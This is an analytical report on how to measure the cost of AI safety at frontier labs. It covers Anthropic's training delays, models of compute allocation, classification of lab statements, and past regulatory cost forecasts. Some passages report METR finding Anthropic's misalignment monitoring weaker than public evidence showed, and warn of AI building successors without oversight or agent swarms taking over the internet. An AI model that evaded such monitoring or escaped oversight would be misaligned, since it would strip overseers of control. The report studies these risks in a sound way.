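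- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Once the model is cleared for internal use, researchers may use it for security, alignment and safety during that time.

ABC News reports that the delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". He gave no amount. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead, again without a figure. The rise in Anthropic's share price that day doesn't measure the cost either, since it reflects what investors believe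 about all future profits.

Some of this spending predated the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's registration statement, the document it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, already mentioned a decision to delay pretraining of a new base model "for more than a month". Both documents probably describe the same delay, so an analyst who recorded each one would count it twice. Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company saw the November date or will see the day training begins. False statements in a registration statement carry legal risk, so there is reason to believe that Anthropic did delay training, but the only evidence for the length of the delay is the company's own account.

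Tech Trenches describes a longer delay that attracted less attention. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. The delay was nearly three times as long as the six-week one, but Anthropic could use the finished model internally in the meantime, whereas the November decision postponed the training of a new model. Delaying a release mainly reduces sales, while delaying training mainly slows improvement.

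The 14-day wait probably has a small effect on pace. If a new model would make capability research 10 percent faster, waiting two weeks to use it delays progress by little more than a day. If the model would double the speed, the delay is a week.

### What the spending displaces

A lab that pauses one model can use its chips for others. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Compute for other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI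 analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

The restriction slowed work on Astra, but most of the compute went to other models, so it would be wrong to record the whole 59.2 percent as safety spending. Some of the other work may have been safety research, and some may have advanced capability in other ways.

Money and compute for safety can also come from outside capability research. Gan's paper on the allocation of frontier compute compares two sources, capability research and customers. In its scenario, if the lab raises the safety share of its compute from 5 to about 15 percent and takes the whole increase from customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent and each new level of capability arrives on the same date as before. The chance of catastrophe during the 18-month takeoff period falls from 75 to 58 percent, or to 51 percent if the lab does more of the extra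 safety research early. Both figures depend on the scenario's assumptions about risk. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months.

Taking safety compute from capability research has an additional safety benefit, because a slower lab has more time to learn before it reaches the most dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a unit of compute from that source reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it is finished. Gan finds that taking compute from customers sacrifices less only if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once capability research is finished.

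The answer is different for a lab that already gives most of its compute to research, because each unit removed then delays progress less. Under Gan's model, a lab with more than 64 percent of its compute in research should take safety compute from research, however much compute customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that serving paying customers took no more than 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025, and no more than 27 percent between January and June 2026. The remaining share, at least 73 percent in those six months, suggests that Anthropic should slow capability research instead of rationing customers further. But that share includes free users and internal use, so research could still be below 64 percent.

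Gan measures services by an index rather than by revenue, and assumes that the lab's total compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab does. But a lab that serves fewer customers earns less and may buy fewer chips a year or two later, so taking compute away from customers could eventually slow capability. New capital could postpone this. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, although the same money could have bought chips for capability research.

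The source of the compute also affects tests of whether the curve has moved. The invented lab had 100 units left after serving its customers, and with 20 of them on safety it had a 4 percent chance of an accident at a pace of 89. Suppose it uses 10 for safety at first, then takes another 10 from customers. With 20 units for safety and still 90 for capability, it has a 4 percent chance at a pace of 95. The old curve ruled out that combination for a lab with 100 units, but the lab now has 110. An outsider who didn't know that the extra units came from customers would wrongly conclude that the trade-off had improved.

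### Six weeks and 5 percent in one unit

An analyst needs a common unit to compare a delay with a transfer of compute. Redwood Research suggests effective serial speed, which is a developer's rate of progress relative to what it would be if the developer ignored the danger from its own systems. A safety measure might be equivalent to slowing all the developer's staff and compute by 20 percent. To compare this slowdown with Anthropic's announcement, the analyst can convert it into weeks by estimating how much later the developer reaches the capability it would otherwise have had at the end of some period.

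The table below assumes that the lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and that its pace is proportional to the square root of that compute. "5 percent" means 5 percentage points of total compute, which stay in safety for the whole period. The table also assumes that a delay stops all capability research for six weeks. The middle column covers the next year and keeps compute constant. The last column uses Gan's scenario, in which the period is 18 months and compute doubles every six months, including during a halt.

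| Safety measure | Weeks later, constant compute | Weeks later, growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week halt at the start | 6 | 2.2 |
| Six-week halt just before the end | 6 | 6 |
| 5 points taken from capability research | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 points taken from capability research | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 5 points taken from customers | 0 | 0 |

With constant compute, moving 5 points from capability research slows progress to √(45/50), or about 95 percent, of its former pace. The same progress then takes 5.4 percent more time, so a year's progress takes nearly 55 weeks. The six-week halt delays the lab about twice as much, or roughly as much as moving 10 points, the top of Chen's range, for the whole year.

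If compute is growing quickly, a six-week pause sets a lab back far less early on than near the end. Early on, the lab has few chips, so it misses little research and makes up for it later, when it has many more. The lab can't make up for a pause near the end, so the timing of a pause can matter as much as its length.

Anthropic's delay probably slowed the lab by less than the table suggests, because it postponed one training run while other capability research could continue. If half of the lab's progress had depended on that run and the rest had continued, the six weeks in the middle column would become three. On the other hand, the table leaves out the more than 100 staff who moved. Chen's figure might also refer to research compute alone. In that case, 5 percent would be only 2.5 percentage points of total compute, and the lab would arrive about 1.4 weeks later.

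The common unit measures only the loss of capability. Six weeks of waiting may provide a very different level of protection from six weeks of intensive safety research, even though both delay a lab by the same amount.

### When the figures mislead

Labs can raise their reported safety share by relabeling research. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety, as capability, or as both. Anthropic classified work as capability when it advanced both equally, which, as Soni notes, makes its 6 percent a conservative figure. If another 4 percent of research compute had gone to such work, counting it as safety would raise the share to 10 percent without any change in the research itself. A developer can prevent this by reporting dual-purpose work separately and keeping its classification rules the same from year to year.

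Outsiders can try sorting companies' published research themselves instead of relying on the companies' labels, as *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) does. But companies decide what to publish. A lab that publishes its safety research and keeps its capability research secret will seem to do mostly safety research. If it then publishes even less about capability, its apparent safety share will rise further.

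Accurate spending figures can still overstate protection if developers spend on the wrong measures. Redwood Research describes how outside pressure can cause this. Risk assessors have to concentrate on dangers that they can justify to their audience, so a developer has reason to work on those. Lawmakers have to choose safeguards in advance and tend to need ones that outsiders can verify. Criticism from a company's own staff can also lead it to spend on the wrong measures if the staff haven't thought carefully about which ones help.

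A developer that picks measures for these reasons sits inside its trade-off curve, so it could be much safer at the same pace. The invented lab was in this position when it used half of its safety compute to reassure an audience. Pressure for spending that is easy to see, such as a percentage of compute or a number of weeks, might encourage this choice. Redwood therefore sees an advantage in methods that outsiders can test even if the developer isn't sincerely trying to make them work.

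Spending figures can fail to show that a developer has left an effective safeguard switched off on some platforms. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons-related requests had become far more efficient by 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had left them off on platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report hadn't considered those platforms, and the company later corrected its assessment of the risk as of February from very low to low.

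Independent assessments of risk are a useful check on spending, but even a reassuring one may show little about what the spending achieved. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered one part of Anthropic's February report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR (2026) explained in a summary that, among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

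In October 2026, METR published a review of a later claim by Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was again that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, the low risk in July is poor evidence that Anthropic's safety spending was effective, and a more capable model might be much more dangerous with the same spending.

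## How to find out what people expect safety to cost

To test whether expectations shift the trade-off, an analyst needs to find out who changed their minds about what safety would cost and when, then compare those dates with when the cost itself changed. A lab's financial accounts don't show what its managers expected safety to cost when they decided how much of it to have. The best evidence is what people wrote or said at the time, though the analyst should also note what they wanted from their audience. Recollections are less reliable, because people who know what happened tend to think they expected it.

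An analyst also has to separate beliefs about how much compute safety takes from beliefs about danger. Suppose the invented lab's board decides that an accident would do twice as much harm as it had thought. It might double its safety compute from 10 to 20 units, although it still expects each halving of the accident chance to take 10 units. Another board might double its safety compute because it now expects a halving to take only 5 units, which makes the extra compute more worthwhile. Both boards would announce that they favour more safety, but only the second has changed its believed curve.

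### What labs wrote and signed

In 2023, the leaders of all the major AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk, which emphasised the danger to human existence but asked for no restrictions. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to back that year's open letter calling for a pause. A leader's belief that AI was dangerous was evidently a poor guide to whether they would support slowing down.

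Written policies are more useful, because a company has to decide in advance what it would do. From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. That commitment applied whatever rivals did. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced it with a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which makes delay depend on competitors in three situations:

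- If Anthropic has a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall reduction of risk and delay until it does.
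- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for the same cost or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* treated the revision as a retreat under competitive pressure. In a post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) predicts higher safety costs. It writes that it introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs", but that the measures it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company. For example, it cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

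But Anthropic also writes that in 2023 it already expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. By 2026 it had found that governments were moving slowly and that its own tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. It also thought rivals were likely enough to push ahead without strong safeguards that it should prepare for that. If this account is right, the main change was in what Anthropic expected of others. An analyst should check the account against the 2023 text, because Anthropic wrote the account two and a half years later to explain a controversial decision.

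The same post partly supports the view that expectations can lower costs. Anthropic says its policy spurred it to develop more accurate classifiers, because it knew it would need them to meet its own standard. In this account, the expectation came before the improvement, as the view predicts. But the company has an interest in showing that its policy worked, and it doesn't estimate how good the classifiers would have been without the policy.

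Anyone who keeps a record of such policies has to save each version. Anthropic issued four more versions by July 8, bringing the total since September 2023 to nine, including five in 2026. An analyst who saved only a link might mistake July's wording for February's.

### From the pause proposal to Amodei's essay

On June 4, Anthropic asked for a mechanism to let developers around the world pause together. No frontier lab had explicitly done so before, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Both are reasons to think the danger has grown. The request for a joint pause is about competition, because a lab that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that don't.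 Neither part of the announcement implies that any particular safeguard has become more or less expensive.

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, shows a clearer change of mind about cost. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a law written then could easily have forced companies to do pointless work while missing the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported only transparency rules. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough for compulsory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In other words, he expects the same burden on companies to produce more safety than it would have two years earlier. He attributes this to better knowledge of the dangers, which counts as a change in technology.

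The petition "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. In it, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The number of signers depends on the day; thezvi counts 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison counts 1,324.

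The signers described a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to hold back alone. Axios summarised this as an acknowledgement that no individual lab can afford to slow down. That is a stronger claim, because a lab under pressure might still decide to accept the loss. The signers' argument also fits a fixed trade-off curve, since what rivals do affects how many customers a cautious lab loses but not how much staff time and compute its tests take.

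On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to slow capability improvements whenever safeguards can't keep pace. According to Business Standard, he wrote that slowing down hadn't made much sense to him in 2023, because models were too weak to work coherently as agents or to carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He called the situation in 2026 "totally different", because current models provide much more evidence about what they can do and how they fail.

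Amodei's belief about the danger had clearly changed. He warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet. His belief about what a delay achieves seems to have changed too. He now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it to improve alignment. They would presumably have learned less from a delay in 2023, when they had only that year's models to study. Suppose a year's delay would have cut the chance of an accident from 16 to 14 percent in 2023, but would cut it from 16 to 8 percent today. Each month of delay would then reduce the risk four times as much as it would have in 2023.

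Taken at face value, the essay therefore shows that Amodei came to see the trade-off as more favourable, which he attributes to more capable models. This fits the view that technology moves the trade-off, but it doesn't support the view that expectations do, since he doesn't suggest that anyone's forecast made delay more productive. The essay is also weak evidence of what he believed in 2023. The 2023 letters are consistent with his account, because he didn't back the pause, but they can't confirm his reasons.

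### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to list what could go wrong. The risk factors section of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is useful because management wrote it for people deciding whether to buy. But it only shows what the company told investors, who may have believed something else.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the most relevant passage, in which Anthropic wrote that taking precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that don't take them. But "could" covers anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty, and Anthropic doesn't say how large any slowdown would be. An earlier draft was no more precise. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), Anthropic called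 safety work "resource-intensive" in that draft and described its returns as unclear, but didn't disclose how much it spent.

Anthropic also warned investors about the consequences of too little safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping rules that would hurt Anthropic's business. Investors who believe both warnings might expect safety spending to lower profits by slowing the company down, and to raise them by preventing accidents. But Anthropic's safety measures can do little about accidents at other labs, so an investor who thinks most of the risk comes from those labs will see less financial benefit in Anthropic's spending.

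The draft also linked revenue to new models. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A reader might infer that a six-month delay in new models would eliminate most of the company's revenue.

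That would be a mistake, because the share depends mainly on how often a company releases models and how fast customers switch to them. If a company releases a model every four months and all its customers switch at once, all its revenue comes from models less than six months old. If it released a model every eight months and kept every customer, the share would fall to an average of 75 percent with no loss of revenue. A slower company would lose some customers to rivals, but we can't tell how many from the 80 percent figure.

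The length of the risk section isn't informative either. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, from CBS News, cites Jay Ritter, a specialist in share listings, who points out that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Lawyers have good reason to add more, since investors can sue over a risk the company failed to mention. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from thezvi, reads the filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, despite the 93 pages.

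To find out what investors expect, an analyst has to ask them or infer it from what they do. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because the law requires it to balance their interests against its public mission. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, a research firm, told the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that investors should ask what model misbehaviour means for AI companies' ability to grow. Neither gave a figure. A survey could ask investment analysts how much lower a lab's revenue would be next year if it held back each new model for three months, both if rivals did the same and if they didn't. Repeating the survey every quarter would show how the answers change. An analyst could also use share prices, but these combine beliefs about safety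 costs with beliefs about everything else that affects a company's value.

### What the public would accept

Surveys of the public usually measure how much people are willing to give up for safety, not how much they expect to have to give up. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two AI policies in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. Eighty percent thought the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer such rules.

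The wording combines AI safety with data security, so people who worry only about their personal data would also have chosen the rules. It also leaves "more slowly" undefined, and someone who accepts a one-month delay might not accept a five-year one.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent thought developers should wait for proof that it is safe and controllable, or should never build it. This question doesn't mention any sacrifice, so it comes closer to measuring how dangerous people think superhuman AI would be. The two surveys don't form a trend, because the difference between 80 and 64 percent could come entirely from the questions. Even if pollsters repeated one of these questions word for word, a change of 2 or 3 points could be chance.

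A better survey would give each respondent a specific price or delay, chosen at random. One group could read that a safety rule would add $1 a month to the price of an AI subscription, another $5 and another $20. If 70, 55 and 30 percent accepted, the typical respondent's limit would lie between $5 and $20. The survey should then ask other respondents how much they expect such a rule to add to the price. If people would pay $10 but expect to pay $20, learning that the real figure is $5 could turn them from opponents into supporters without any change in their fear of AI or their budgets. Pollsters who hadn't asked about expected prices might think the public had become more worried.

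### Can anyone believe the labs?

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares when their leaders called for restraint. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, thought that some of the warnings might be "PR and marketing", according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a race to spend billions on ever more capable models may be a poor sales pitch, which would make a slowdown commercially attractive.

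On the other hand, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that a company seeking a valuation in the trillions is under pressure to keep offering better models. If that pressure is stronger, a leader who wants to sell shares would do better not to mention slowing down. A listing could therefore bias what leaders say in either direction, so an analyst can't correct for it by simply discounting their warnings. Comparing documents written for different audiences can help. The State of AI argues that Anthropic risked little by talking about catastrophe while this distinguished it from its rivals, but that a prospectus carries legal liability. Anthropic's February policy, which commits it to very little if it has no lead, and its October filing both show a reluctance to slow down alone. The two documents had very different purposes, so the reluctance is probably genuine.

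Another objection is that established labs welcome rules that keep newcomers out. A compulsory $10 million audit would take 0.1 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10 percent from one that earns $100 million. A large lab with this motive would exaggerate the danger and understate the cost of complying, so its claim that safeguards came "at reasonable costs" deserves some suspicion.

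Anthropic has partial answers to this worry. Amodei's June proposal covers only models above a compute threshold, and Anthropic asks regulators in a footnote to its February policy to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Amodei also wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on models whose weights anyone can download. But a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier would still have to cross the threshold. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes nearly the opposite accusation. He told Axios that the labs had stalled meaningful regulation for years, which is hard to reconcile with a long-standing plan to shut out competitors. A company could still oppose rules in general and support the few that suit it.

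Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of sincerity than any of these statements. Ten days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic released a more capable model, Opus 5.5. The company said its call for a slower pace concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS. The release is consistent with the essay, but Anthropic gave up nothing by making it, so it can't show that the company meant what it wrote. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that earlier that month, Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its newest models because customers had complained about refusals. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, and Anthropic later postponed training its next model. These two decisions are better evidence because each company gave up something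 that a company interested only in publicity would have kept.

A lab's actions show what it was willing to give up, but not why. A lab that delays a model may think that the danger has grown, that a delay will achieve more than it used to, or that its rivals are about to delay too. An analyst therefore needs both the action, to judge whether the lab was serious, and the lab's statements, to identify which belief changed.

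### A rule for classifying statements

Two people should classify each statement independently, using its original wording, and compare their answers afterwards. For each of the following beliefs, they record whether the speaker reports a change, and in which direction:

1. Danger: AI is more or less likely to cause harm than the speaker used to think, or the harm would be greater or smaller.
2. Cost of safety: the same level of safety takes more or less compute, money, time or capability than the speaker used to think.
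3. Other people's conduct: rivals or governments will do more or less for safety than the speaker used to think.
4. Budget: the speaker is willing to give up more or less for safety than before.

A statement can report several changes. The classifiers leave an entry blank if they would have to guess, and they mark any earlier belief that the speaker describes only in hindsight. The table shows the rule applied to Anthropic's February policy and its explanatory post, read together, and to Amodei's September essay.

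| Belief | Policy revision, February 2026 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Blank, because Anthropic found its tests ambiguous | Higher |
| Cost of safety | No clear change, because Anthropic recalls expecting high costs later on | Lower, because a year of delay now removes more risk |
| Other people's conduct | Less help from governments than it had hoped for | Blank |
| Budget | Lower if Anthropic has no significant lead | Higher |
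| Earlier belief described in hindsight? | Yes | Yes |

The entry for a lower cost of safety in Amodei's essay is the least certain in the table, because it depends on reading his remark about better evidence as a reason that delay is now more useful. A stricter classifier might leave it blank. The date is also uncertain, because September 12 is only the latest day he could have changed his mind. His June essay already contains a similar argument about regulation, so a fall in the cost of some safeguard in July or August might not have come before the change in his beliefs.

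## Checking forecasts of safety costs against actual costs

A cost forecast made before a safety rule takes effect records what someone expected safety to cost, and researchers can later compare it with what companies spent. In older industries, companies have often spent less than regulators forecast. This supports the view that expectations shift the trade-off curve, but only if people found cheaper ways to comply because they expected the rule. The forecaster may instead have miscalculated, or the cost may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the rule.

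### Dividing up the error

Suppose a government forecasts that a new law will require AI developers to run 100 safety tests a year at $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. The developers end up spending $3.6 million. The table divides the $6.4 million gap into its causes, using invented figures.

| Cause | Cost after allowing for it | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developers needed only 80 tests | $8.0 million | $2.0 million |
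| Chips became cheaper, which took 25 percent off the cost of each test | $6.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Better methods took off another 25 percent, as they did for a similar test that no law required | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Methods for the compulsory test improved even more | $3.6 million | $0.9 million |

Only the last $0.9 million, or 14 percent of the gap, is evidence that the law led to innovation, and even that figure could be too high or too low. It is too high if developers saved some of the money by running shallower tests than the forecaster had assumed, which provide less protection. If developers reused their new methods for the optional test, the comparison leaves out part of the law's effect and the figure is too low.

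### Forecasts for older rules

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the best-known check of this kind, compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of what the rules cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. But the two main American regulators in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), were often right about unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, and when they were wrong, they overestimated about as often as they underestimated.

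An earlier version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), is more detailed and covers 25 rules on pollution, workplace safety and traffic. It counts a forecast as about right if the later figure was within 25 percent of it or within the forecaster's own margin of error.

| What regulators forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the rule, such as tons of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
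| Cost per unit of effect | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The top row helps explain why total costs were so often below forecast. Some rules cost companies less because they achieved less than regulators had expected. After OSHA's 1976 rule on coke-oven fumes, for example, the industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many companies didn't fully comply. OSHA's lead rule is an even clearer example. Reducing lead in factory air was more expensive than OSHA had thought, so companies gave workers protective gear instead. They spent less in total than OSHA had forecast, but in 1994 lead levels were still above the legal limit. An analyst who looked only at total spending would have wrongly concluded that protection was cheap.

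Other forecasts were too high because companies found better methods. Within a year of OSHA's rule on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, a new process had reduced workers' exposure and improved production. Direct costs were 20 to 25 percent of the forecast. Sometimes the better method took little invention. Regulators expected a limit on one chemical to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took various precautions and destroyed three.

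The clearest case of people acting on an expected rule is the phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In May 1986, 16 months before countries signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs, the research organisation RAND made an estimate of the cost that was too high overall. Companies searched intensively for substitutes over the next two years. In 1986, nobody had a commercial way to produce the coolant HFC-134a, but from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. Car makers had little reason to replace a working coolant except that they expected to lose it. By August 1988, the EPA's more pessimistic cost estimate was roughly right for the cuts that followed.

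Harrington and colleagues also point out that a high forecast can itself help lower the actual cost. If an industry warns that a rule would ruin it and wins a delay, it has more time to find a cheaper method. People will later ridicule the warning, though it might have been accurate if the rule had taken effect at once.

Forecasters also have reasons to give high cost estimates. A company that doesn't yet know the final rule may quote the price of equipment already on sale instead of paying engineers to find something better. Regulators sometimes deliberately estimate the maximum cost, because a court may ask them to prove that companies can afford the rule. Companies complain when a forecast is too low but rarely when it is too high, so regulators correct more of the low ones.

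But some forecasts were too low. The EPA underestimated the cost of banning the pesticide aldicarb because the substitutes were much less effective than it had predicted. A rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast, though Harrington and colleagues left it out of their sample because it was not an environmental or workplace health rule. Expected innovation may also not happen. OSHA had hoped for new smelting technologies when it wrote the lead rule, but the only American smelter that used one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s.

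The sample probably exaggerates how often forecasts are too high. Very few rules use economic incentives, such as tradable permits or fees, but eight of the 25 in the sample did, and regulators overestimated costs for seven of those eight. Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can also suggest a tendency to overestimate where none exists. If a regulator forecasts $10 million for each of two rules, and they cost $5 million and $15 million, the forecasts are right on average, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33.

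Unit costs may be hard to predict because companies don't always comply in the ways regulators expect. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined evidence on 13 major EPA rules and found that for nearly 70 percent of them, companies complied in substantially different ways from those the EPA had expected. Only a few of the reviewed studies provided evidence on total cost.

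### Sulphur dioxide and the railways

In 1990, the United States passed a law to cut power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, to half their 1980 level. The government issued a limited number of permits, each allowing one ton of emissions, and let plants trade them. Officials later celebrated the low price of permits, about $100 in 1997, by contrasting it with early warnings of $1,500 a ton.

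Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, thought that comparison was flawed, partly because the early estimates were mostly for a later and stricter phase of the programme. They estimated what the programme would cost in 2010 if plants used the cheapest mix of methods. The figures in the table are modelled costs in 1995 dollars, not recorded spending.

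| Estimate | Total cost per year | Cost of removing the last ton |
|---|---|---|
| EPA forecast from 1990 | $2.3–5.9 billion | $579–760 |
| Carlson and colleagues, with 1989 prices and technology | $1.90 billion | $560 |
| Carlson and colleagues, if technical progress stops in 1995 | $1.51 billion | $436 |
| Carlson and colleagues, preferred estimate | $1.04 billion | $291 |

With 1989 prices and technology, removing the last ton of emissions would have cost almost as much as the EPA had forecast. The EPA's estimate of the cost per ton was therefore reasonable in 1989, and it proved wrong because prices and technology changed afterwards. The forecast of total cost was too high partly because emissions were already falling, so plants had about 2 million fewer tons to remove than the EPA had expected.

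Better technology explains only a small part of the change in unit cost. Between 1985 and 1995, the cost of removing a ton of sulphur dioxide by switching to cleaner coal fell by about $250 at a typical plant in the programme's first phase. Cheaper fuel accounted for $200 of this and better technology for $50. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) traces much of the fuel saving to laws of 1976 and 1980 that let American railways set their own rates. Congress didn't pass these laws to reduce pollution, but the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the Midwest then fell by more than half.

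If the 1990 law caused all of the technical progress and none of the fall in fuel prices, it accounts for a fifth of the $250. The true share could be smaller, because some of the progress came from general improvements in generating electricity. It could also be larger, since Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that permit trading may have sped up the changes in both fuel prices and technology.

Forecasts of savings can also be too optimistic. Carlson and colleagues predicted that trading would eventually save $784 million a year compared with a uniform limit on emission rates. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) estimated in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* that it saved about $200 million in 2002. They call this a lower bound because the limit on emissions was looser that year than it would later have become, and because they left out the benefit of saving permits for later.

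The permit market also shows how quickly expectations can move a price, even when the technology stays the same. On July 11, 2008, a court struck down a rule that would have tightened the limit, and the price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 in a day. It fell because plants had less reason to expect that permits would be scarce, not because equipment for removing sulphur had become cheaper.

### Do higher costs lead to more invention?

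*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether inventors respond to energy prices. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003) reports that in 11 energy technologies, a lasting 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually increased patenting by about 3.5 percent. Inventors could respond quickly. They applied for 10 American solar-energy patents in 1972, before the oil crisis, and 218 in 1975.

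Popp had no record of what inventors expected, so he assumed that they judged future prices from past ones, giving less weight to older prices:

*P*ₜ + *λP*ₜ₋₁ + *λ*²*P*ₜ₋₂ + …

Here *P*ₜ is the price in year *t*, and he estimated *λ* at 0.829. With that value, inventors make 31 percent of their eventual response to a price rise within two years and 61 percent within five. If AI researchers adjusted this slowly, a two-year test of whether expected demand makes safeguards cheaper would miss more than two-thirds of the effect. They may well adjust faster, especially if a law gives them a date to prepare for.

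Research also yields less as inventors use up the best ideas. Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Many patents have little commercial value, so a rise in patents doesn't show that anything became cheaper. In another study, of 13 energy-intensive industries, Popp estimated that new technology accounted for about a third of the change in energy use after a price change. Companies made the rest with methods they already had, moving along an existing curve.

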